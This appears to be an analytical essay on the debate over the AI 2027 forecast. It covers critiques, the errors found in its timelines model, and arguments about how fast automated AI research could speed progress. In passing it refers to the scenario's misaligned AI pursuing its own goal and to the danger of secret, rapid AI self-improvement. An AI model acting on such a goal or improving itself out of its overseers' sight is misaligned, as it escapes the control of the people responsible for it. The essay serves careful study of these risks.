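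Concrete details are less useful for exposing errors in a forecast when the forecasters never expected those details to come true. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he and his co-authors had forced themselves to pick a specific goal for the misaligned AI, although they gave that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If it turns out wrong, that will reveal little about the rest of the forecast. Concreteness exposes errors only where the forecasters have said beforehand which predictions they stand behind. For the timing and speed of takeoff, those predictions are in the supplementary forecasts more than in the story.

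Marcus also argued that AI 2027 never explains how each new agent comes about. The scenario does name techniques, but nobody had shown that they would work at the required scale. His most technical objection concerned synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems generate themselves. Developers can generate endless problems in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. They cannot do the same for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. AI research falls in between. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

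Finally, he thought the scenario would backfire. He wrote that stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money, and that stories about a race between the US and China encourage hawks in both countries.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna rejected the whole premise of AI 2027. On a podcast recorded on 21 April (Bender and Hanna, 2025, *AGI*), they called the scenario science fiction and said they would sooner ridicule it than debate it. They objected in particular to a footnote that invites readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". Bender considers language models to be machines for producing synthetic text, and she thinks it is a consequential mistake to treat their output as the work of something that understands. Her objection concerns how people should treat the output, but it doesn't settle whether a system could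 produce working research code, which the takeoff argument depends on.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who study how well machine learning systems work in practice, published the most developed alternative to AI 2027 in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

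They distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method, and a product that uses the model to draft legal filings is an application. Adoption is a law firm's decision to use the product, which may mean changing who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes. Each stage moves at its own speed, so a sudden improvement in methods need not have sudden effects.

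Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also described Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

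Even when the risks are low, people take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

AI applications also need real-world experience to improve. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed the cars onto more realistic roads, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and some new knowledge requires drug trials or other experiments on people, which no society will allow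 without limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described two delays: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought benchmarks hide these problems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests recall of law much more than the skills lawyers use at work. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, had a similar worry about AI 2027. He expected AI systems to beat humans on all public benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still have gaps that only specialists with private data could fill. Lifland replied that the timelines forecast already allowed for a gap between benchmarks and real work. Philip answered that the forecast left out some of the gaps he had in mind.

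Much of this evidence is about AI's effects on the economy rather than what AI systems can do, which is the subject of takeoff scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument holds even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". A reader could therefore accept nearly all of their argument and still expect a company to develop superintelligence while most hospitals are using old software.

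*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, presses this point. In AI 2027, the adopters who matter are AI labs, governments and armed forces. Labs face little regulation, know how to use AI and already work with their own latest models. The reply also argues that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it seems, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still making the decision. The point about labs is much stronger, because a takeoff through research automation needs rapid adoption at only a few companies.

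Anton Leicht, a policy writer, argued that investors will keep paying for larger data centres only if AI products succeed in the wider economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that private demonstrations could keep investors interested for the year or so that an intelligence explosion would take. They may be right, but their reply depends on a short takeoff, which critics dispute.

### Self-improvement and superintelligence

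Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that research would speed up so much. They noted that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but it was not clear that progress was keeping pace. Researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, on which almost all of today's AI depends. A study of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble catching on in fields that publish more papers. Thousands of copies of one AI system might converge on the same ideas even more than people do. AI 2027 reduces its multipliers only slightly to account for this.

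Since AI development already relies heavily on AI, they expected automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project replied that its own model has no such moment either, and that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

This stems from a disagreement about where the obstacles are. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They argued that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. For example, if learning to run a business requires years of running businesses, a better algorithm will not remove the need for that experience.

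The AI Futures Project answered that future systems may learn more from less data. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, which suggests that self-driving cars took so long because they learn inefficiently. The example shows that faster learning is possible, but not how soon automated researchers would discover how to achieve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence start with the concept itself. They objected that intelligence isn't well defined across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale, though people often picture one that runs from mice through chimpanzees and humans to future AI systems. They preferred to ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. In their view, humans have gained power mostly through tools and knowledge, with little change to their brains, and AI is another such tool. A fair test would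 therefore compare an AI system with people who use AI systems.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected few real tasks to resemble chess, where fast calculation gives machines an overwhelming advantage. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought skilled teams with simple software could already forecast nearly as well as the available information allows.

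The AI Futures Project mocked the conceptual objection by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a satirical paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, yet a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. The parody answers the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, since "better than the best human at every cognitive task" does not require a single scale. It does not address how much better than people a system can become at any given task. For a fast takeoff, the most important task is AI research, and neither chess nor election forecasting is a good guide to how far AI could surpass people at it.

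Many readers had warmed to the normal-technology view because GPT-5 disappointed them. In the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor told them that this was a mistake. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough was a good reason to change one's mind about their view. Better benchmark scores alone are therefore unlikely to change their own minds. But they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

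### What the two sides agreed on

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, brought the two groups together. In July 2025 he, Kapoor and Larsen attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted what became *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine Asterisk published on its blog on 12 November. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were also authors.

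All five defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a broadly normal technology until then, and that automating one part of AI research will speed up progress without making it explode, because other parts will hold it back. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology at all if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade.

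They all thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none would be very surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely".

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
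| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively | Not soon, and not from work in the lab alone |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, limit it |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close research automation is | Little about how easy the real job is to automate |
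| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Will humans still outperform AI at many jobs? | Not once strong AGI exists | Yes, for at least the next 50 years |

The three medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 when AI 2027 came out. The authors attributed the change to events since then and to improvements in their timelines model.

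The five also agreed that there should be independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and no autonomous AI control of critical systems. They thought rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to this without expecting an intelligence explosion, because they saw transparency as useful with or without one.

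The two sides could agree on so much because the mechanism in AI 2027 has its largest effect late. Its authors expect life to look fairly ordinary until AI systems can do nearly all of AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep looking ordinary after that. An unremarkable 2026 would therefore fit both views. The Asterisk article's five authors recognised this difficulty and said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrived.

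### How the reception looked to Lifland

In an AXRP interview released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland said AI 2027 had received about as much attention as he would have expected in the top tenth of outcomes. He said the reaction was mostly positive, including from people who thought the forecast was wrong but worth reading.

He thought readers had focused on the date more than the authors had anticipated, partly because of the title. VentureBeat's *2027 AGI forecast maps a 24 month sprint to human level AI* also focused on the date, calling the arrival of AGI in 2027 the scenario's most notable prediction. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Lifland still thought that many people had changed their minds in the right direction, towards believing that advanced AI could come soon. But people can believe that without having a view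 on how fast takeoff would be.

He had hoped that others would build on the scenario, and given how many people had read it, the follow-up work disappointed him. Several people submitted alternative scenarios, but he found them less exciting than he had wanted. He gave more credit to the critics who had found faults in the timelines model. Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong and Reddit, pointed out some of the faults first, and a blogger called titotal then published a much longer critique.

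## The errors found in the timelines model

The pseudonymous critic titotal is a computational physicist who claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it. They had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed their mind after a video about it drew millions of views. Their critique, published in June 2025, covers only the timelines forecast, which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. They read the simulation code, about 300 lines, alongside the write-up. Peter Johnson had already experimented with the code and told Lifland on LessWrong that its results barely depended on how capable AI was at the start.

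### A curve that reaches infinity

Both critics objected most to the forecast's faster curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The forecast gave this curve a 40% to 45% probability. The write-up contained no equation for it, so titotal derived one.

Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the time the first doubling takes, and a the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − a), then T₀(1 − a)², and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives

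t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving this for n, and using the fact that n doublings multiply the horizon by 2^n, gives the horizon at any time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1. As t approaches T₀/a, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With T₀ at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. After that date the formula gives meaningless answers, such as the complex number titotal got for 2030.

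Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was about ten doublings away, and Lifland's was about sixteen. The table shows how long each would take to reach for different values of a, not counting any speed-up from AI assistance.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Ten doublings | Sixteen doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain exponential) | 45 months | 72 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 50 months | 90 months |
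| 10% (AI 2027) | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

When *a* is 10%, the large disagreement between the two forecasters about what a superhuman coder needs makes a difference of only about eight months. The choice of *a* matters much more for Lifland's threshold, but the April model fixed it at 10% in every run, and titotal found no explanation for the figure. Lifland had tried letting it vary and thought, from a quick look, that this made little difference. He included the uncertainty in a later version.

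The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/a, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date however weak today's systems are. Johnson tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. A plain exponential would then need almost 36 more doublings, or over 13 more years, but the accelerating curve reaches Lifland's threshold only about eight months later. In the full simulation, which mixes several kinds of curve, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date hardly changed.

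Ryan Greenblatt, a machine learning researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked in the LessWrong discussion whether it was reasonable to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year when AI systems had a 15-nanosecond horizon. He could accept a model that was bad only at its extremes. Johnson replied that the median had the same problem. If accelerating runs make up 45% of the total and nearly all of them finish before the plain exponential runs, the median run is among the fastest ninth or so of the plain exponential ones. One reader pointed out that adding uncertainty to the plain exponential runs would, oddly, tend to make the median earlier.

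Lifland at first defended the model, then agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. In their full reply, late in 2025, the authors argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker system should start with much slower ones. This is a sensible repair, and it means that the nanosecond test doesn't refute accelerating growth as such. But the test did show that, for close to half of the probability, the forecast date came almost entirely from T₀, which was estimated from a few recent models, and a, which was chosen by judgement.

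### The case for an infinite horizon

The authors withdrew one of their reasons for expecting acceleration. They had argued that the trend should tilt upwards because companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that earlier release makes progress in public models look faster than the true trend. If the delay used to be seven months and is now one, some of the apparent speed-up comes from the shorter delay.

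Another reason was METR's recent data, which showed a doubling time of about three and a half months in 2024–2025, compared with seven months over the period since 2019. The forecasters later agreed with titotal that this was weak evidence, since the speedup could be a temporary jump or the start of a new, faster exponential.

They relied more on an argument about very capable systems. A time horizon is defined by how long a task takes people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must become infinite by that amount. Exponential growth would keep it finite, so growth must at some stage become faster than exponential.

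The conclusion depends on success rates staying high on very long tasks. If an AI completes a slightly smaller share of tasks each time their length doubles, its success rate eventually falls below 80%, and its horizon is finite even if it is better than any human. Lifland thought this possible but unlikely. He imagined human coders working 100 times faster, with time for 100 separate attempts at a task. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success and they could tell when one had worked, they would succeed about 87% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but real attempts are not, because someone who misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake each time.

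Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, that doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. Lifland used a second argument to address the timing. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long project to another, so later doublings should be easier. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, because tutorials for short tasks are much more common than records of long ones.

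titotal then worked out what the curve implies at the top. With the forecast's central inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. In that time a company could not add much computing power, data or staff, and the curve is supposed to describe progress before any help from AI researchers, which the model counts separately. It is hard to see what would make a system so much more reliable in five weeks. Lifland's point about transferable skills is the nearest thing to an answer, but it explains why the step might be easier without explaining why it would be that quick.

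After the exchange, the authors believed they should have given acceleration more than 45%. Lifland also tested the shape of the curve against his intuitions by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied. He expected substantial acceleration to begin once horizons reached weeks or months, so he judged that the formula accelerated too much at short horizons, where AI systems were in 2025. He kept it because he had found nothing better that was equally simple.

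### The same progress sped up twice

The model has a second source of acceleration, which is that AI assistance speeds up research. This applies to every run, so even the "exponential" ones grow faster than exponentially. titotal thought the label was misleading, and the forecasters added a qualification to it. Johnson objected that the forecasters might be counting the same evidence twice. If AI assistance was already speeding up research, it could explain METR's recent faster doublings by itself, and those data would then not support the other kind of acceleration.

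The code for this second source contained the most consequential bug. Lifland's central estimate was that AI assistance made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The code multiplied this speedup by a constant factor for each equal stretch of progress between the two points, so the speedup halfway was the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06.

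Lifland had meant the program to apply this interpolation only to the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1. That part should grow from 0.1 to 7.5, so its halfway value should be √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The model averages this algorithmic multiplier with a fixed 1 for progress that comes from computing power. With the bug, overall progress at the halfway point was about twice as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.4 times or so.

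titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. In the faulty version the multiplier keeps shrinking towards zero in earlier years, which makes no sense for a quantity that compares research with AI help to research without it. The code implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A commenter on LessWrong suggested treating progress as a constant human contribution plus a growing AI contribution, which is the form that Lifland had intended.

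### Fitting the past

When titotal ran the model backwards with Jurkovic's central inputs, the accelerating curve missed most of the results METR had already measured. The exponential curve came closer but did not fit well.

With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits past data much better, and the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. The authors admitted they had been lucky, since they had not run this check before publishing. They also gave little weight to systems older than GPT-3.5, because METR had measured those on a different set of very short tasks.

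In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought titotal demanded too close a match. He argued that the acceleration starts only once AI becomes useful for research, so nobody should expect the curves to hold when extended back in time. That is a fair point about the idea, but the April model had no threshold at which acceleration began. Mowshowitz said that anyone using the model with a much lower starting horizon would need to add one.

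A good fit would have proved little in any case, because METR's original data had only 11 points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each, and the results were almost indistinguishable over the measured period. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves for which someone could make a plausible case, without endorsing any of them:

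| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
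| Growth that levels off | never | never |

The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. It weakens confidence in any particular date more than it weakens the idea that the date could be early. Five of the six curves reach even the harder threshold within about ten years, and a simple exponential at the recent pace reaches the easier one in 2027. titotal attributed this to what the curves share, including the assumptions that the trend continues and that METR's tasks measure the right thing.

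METR's tasks are mostly well specified, with a clear way to check the result. In a related LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that predicting automated AI research from a year-long horizon on such tasks requires many further assumptions. For example, choosing research projects and managing the work may be harder to automate than the coding.

### Where the code and the write-up differed

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, benchmarks and gaps, which they had described as starting from a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. titotal found no such curve in the simulation. Instead, the forecasters had entered their own date ranges for when AI would match the best humans on the benchmark. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

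titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on learning that the ranges did appear in a table in the write-up. The authors said that the curve had informed their estimates, agreed that they should have made this clearer, and changed the text. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose in the model. It was a leftover from a version that predated METR's paper on time horizons, and they left it out of the model that replaced this one.

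titotal was on weaker ground in objecting that the forecasters had guessed the highest possible score. They had set the ceiling at 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit suggested that AI had almost stopped improving, at a score of about 0.5. The benchmark's own reference solutions score 1.0, so that ceiling is certainly too low. A forecaster who knows this has good reason to override the fit.

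A graph on the AI 2027 website showed past time horizons and a curve rising to the superhuman coder, but the curve did not come from the timelines model. Alexander and Kokotajlo compared new AI models with this curve in public. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the timelines model used 10%. The original version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes, when METR had measured 15. Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent typical runs, and the authors later found another bug in the program that had drawn it.

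Alex Turner, a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, said it was "deceptive" to include the graph. He asked why the team had not plotted a run from the real model that matched the story. Kokotajlo agreed they should have, but said "it was annoying and would have taken more time", and that the approximation had seemed good enough given the huge uncertainty.

The authors' full reply pointed out that the real model's typical path to a 2027 superhuman coder was lower in 2025 than the curve they had published. New results would have looked like stronger support for early dates if they had published the real path, so it is unlikely that they chose the curve to exaggerate the evidence. But readers who checked new results against the graph mistakenly thought they were testing the forecast.

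### How far the date moved

The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes. In his first reply, in June, Lifland wrote that the criticisms would not change the team's overall median much. He later crossed this out and wrote that they plausibly would.

By then he had revised the model once, in May. The revision let the rate of acceleration vary, allowed acceleration to begin at a later horizon instead of only at the start, and represented research labour in more detail. The medians for the two methods moved to 2029 and 2030. titotal welcomed the first change but thought most of the original objections still applied, and did not see why growth should run at a steady pace for years and then begin to accelerate.

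According to the late-2025 reply, the corrections together moved the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. They covered everything the two critics had pointed out and a few smaller things the authors had noticed themselves. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing only the bug in the research speed-up, the main direct correction from titotal's critique, moved the median by about nine months.

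A shift of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was less than two and a half years away. But Lifland's overall median in April was already 2030, because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays. The corrections brought the model closer to his existing view, so they did more to weaken its support for a 2027 date than to change his opinion. Readers who had taken the 55% at face value had good reason to change their minds.

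Lifland also thought that anyone who rejected the disputed curve, and was confident that horizons would not accelerate by themselves, should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely. He still put the chance above 10% if the rest of the revised model was right.

### Is a flawed model worth publishing?

titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction. The complaint was that the authors had attached a rough model to a vivid story and presented it as rigorous research, and that people were making life decisions because of it. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and offered no rival forecast.

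The authors replied that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Law school, for instance, has a large upfront cost and benefits spread over decades. They argued that ignoring AI as too speculative amounts to assuming that AGI is far off. They thought intuition combined with a model was better than intuition alone, and called their model the least bad one available. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that most other statements about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

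Several readers pointed out that being the least bad model is a weak defence, because all the available models could be too poor to use. One gave the example of a well-known economics paper on government debt, which politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. A precise number can be worse than none if people trust it more than they would trust an admitted guess. A reader who works on AI governance replied that waiting is also risky, and that some choices have no safe middle option. For example, the best career plan if AGI is three years away may be a poor one if it is thirty years away.

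Both sides could accept publishing the model with a plain warning, and the authors eventually added one. Lifland said in June that he had hesitated to do so, partly because he feared that readers outside his circle would then dismiss the forecast as useless. He deserves credit for admitting this, but the worry suggests he knew that some readers were treating the numbers as firmer than they were.

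The economist Tyler Cowen took the affair as proof that warnings of AI catastrophe need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz called this absurd, since an outside expert had just reviewed the work in public and the authors were correcting it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* added that the drafts had circulated widely before publication and prompted a lot of discussion of technical disagreements. Those readers evidently missed the bug, and journal referees might well have too, because finding it meant running the code, which outsiders could do because the authors had published it.

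### What the errors mean for takeoff

Few machine learning researchers joined the argument. Greenblatt probed the model's behaviour and Turner criticised the graph. Neel Nanda, who had commented on a draft of AI 2027, defended titotal's use of the word "bad" in the critique's title. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Nanda argued that many people read only the title, and that titotal wanted to tell a wide audience that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige. In these exchanges, none of the three argued for or against a takeoff lasting months.

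titotal did not argue about it either, apart from one remark near the end of the critique. They said they were confident that a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms and code without more chips, would not happen. Several readers asked for the reasons, and one of them put the chance at close to 50%.

A wrong date for the superhuman coder does not refute the claim about what happens after one exists. The takeoff forecast uses human-only years and progress multipliers that do not depend on METR's trend and are not affected by the infinite curve or the bug. Mowshowitz therefore concluded that the criticisms changed the dates but not the central ideas, though he guessed that everything would happen more slowly than the authors expected.

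The two forecasts are partly linked, however. Lifland expects slower progress after the superhuman coder if it arrives later, so delaying its forecast arrival by two years is a modest reason to expect a slower takeoff.

The takeoff forecast relies on the same kind of judgement from some of the same people, and is harder to check. titotal could run the timelines model backwards and compare it with six years of measurements. Nobody can check a multiplier of 25 or 250 this way, because no company has had an automated research staff.

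## Whether automated researchers could speed up progress a hundredfold

In AI 2027, the progress multiplier climbs from about 5 to 25, then 250, then 2,000. People who doubted these figures said four things might slow automated researchers: tasks that are hard to automate, a shortage of chips for experiments, improvements that get harder to find, and long training runs.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

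Steve Newman, a software engineer, made the first of these objections in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering for working out how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI automates a fraction p of research work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), even if AI does its part instantly. Automating 95% of the work makes research at most 20 times faster, and only about 12 times faster if AI does that 95% at 30 times human speed. A multiplier of 250 requires AI to take over at least 99.6% of the work, and a multiplier of 2,000 requires at least 99.95%.

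Newman called this "pricing to perfection". Besides running experiments, staff building a model collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and informally check how the new model behaves. Newman expected some of these jobs to be harder to automate than others. He added that Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of this objection in their takeoff forecast. Amdahl's law treats the amount of work as fixed, but an AI that chose experiments three times as informative would need only a third as many, leaving less slow work for people. Newman thought this could not make up for every bottleneck. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill that AI systems would probably acquire long after they could run experiments.

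Ryan Greenblatt, a machine learning researcher at Redwood Research, replied that a superhuman AI researcher leaves no part of the work slow, because by definition it can do the best human researcher's whole job. He compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he treated as needing no computing power. He expected a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, to speed up mathematics more than 1,000 times, even though mathematics also consists of many different tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed his reply.

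Newman then gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, which limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 100. Greenblatt answered that an AI merely as good as people at those ten activities could still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000. Newman objected that speed is of little use where the AI lacks skill, since many fast researchers who choose poor experiments might not be worth much.

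Newman and Greenblatt had different systems in mind. Newman had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that does what people with that job title do. Greenblatt thought it would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He now thought it might take longer to reach the milestones, because people would have to build something close to a general human-level AI without one to help them. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

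Newman was right to concede, but the definition that justifies the multiplier also makes the milestone harder to reach. AI 2027 estimated that humans alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. That estimate was largely a guess, and under this definition it has to cover every obscure task involved in building a model. Lifland told Newman that he had not put much effort into defining which activities counted. He thought this mattered less than Newman did, because he expected AI to improve at most of them at a similar pace.

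A large speed-up might not even require full automation. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, built a model in which extra work on one research task can partly make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes how easily this happens with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI labour is unlimited and the human staff concentrate on the tasks that remain, research output can rise to at most

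(1 / (1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ))

times its original level. At σ = 0, tasks cannot make up for each other at all, and the formula is the same as Amdahl's limit. Automating 95% of tasks then gives a ceiling of 20. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling for the same 95% is about 2,200, and at 0.4 it would be about 150. How well research tasks can stand in for one another therefore matters at least as much as how many of them AI can do.

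### Computing power for experiments

In the exchange with Newman, Greenblatt acknowledged that "compute bottlenecks could be very important here". He thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high but its human-only times were somewhat too long. Overall, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the scenario describes, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Davidson examined the problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He began with a formula that economists use for two inputs that can only partly replace each other, in this case research labour and computing power. If the two have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, multiplying research labour by L changes the pace of software progress by a factor of

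(0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5)^(1/ρ)

The more negative ρ is, the worse labour is at replacing chips. Davidson considered a value of −0.2, which gives these results:

| Research labour compared with today | Pace of software progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.06 |
| 1/10 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 100,000 times | 20 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Frontier companies employ thousands, so research labour might grow a thousandfold or more. According to the table, this would make software progress ten to twenty times faster. Making it 25 times faster would take about three million times as much labour, and making it 250 times faster would be impossible.

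The table also weakens a common argument for large speed-ups. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, and suggest that adding researchers could speed it up just as dramatically. But when labour and chips are poor substitutes for each other, losing researchers slows progress more than adding them speeds it up. Progress is 17 times slower with a hundredth of the labour, but only six times faster with a hundred times as much.

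The limit depends heavily on ρ, however, and would be about 1,000 if ρ were −0.1. A commenter argued that the ratio of labour to computing power has already changed by several orders of magnitude, and that one of the two would have become a hard bottleneck by now if the formula were right. Davidson found this convincing and moved towards values closer to zero. He thought the argument was weaker if researchers need experiments at nearly the size of the largest models, because those experiments need more computing power as the models grow.

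In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to settle the matter with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing power the companies used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to staff. The more easily chips and staff can replace each other, the more computing power per employee a company should buy as chips get cheaper.

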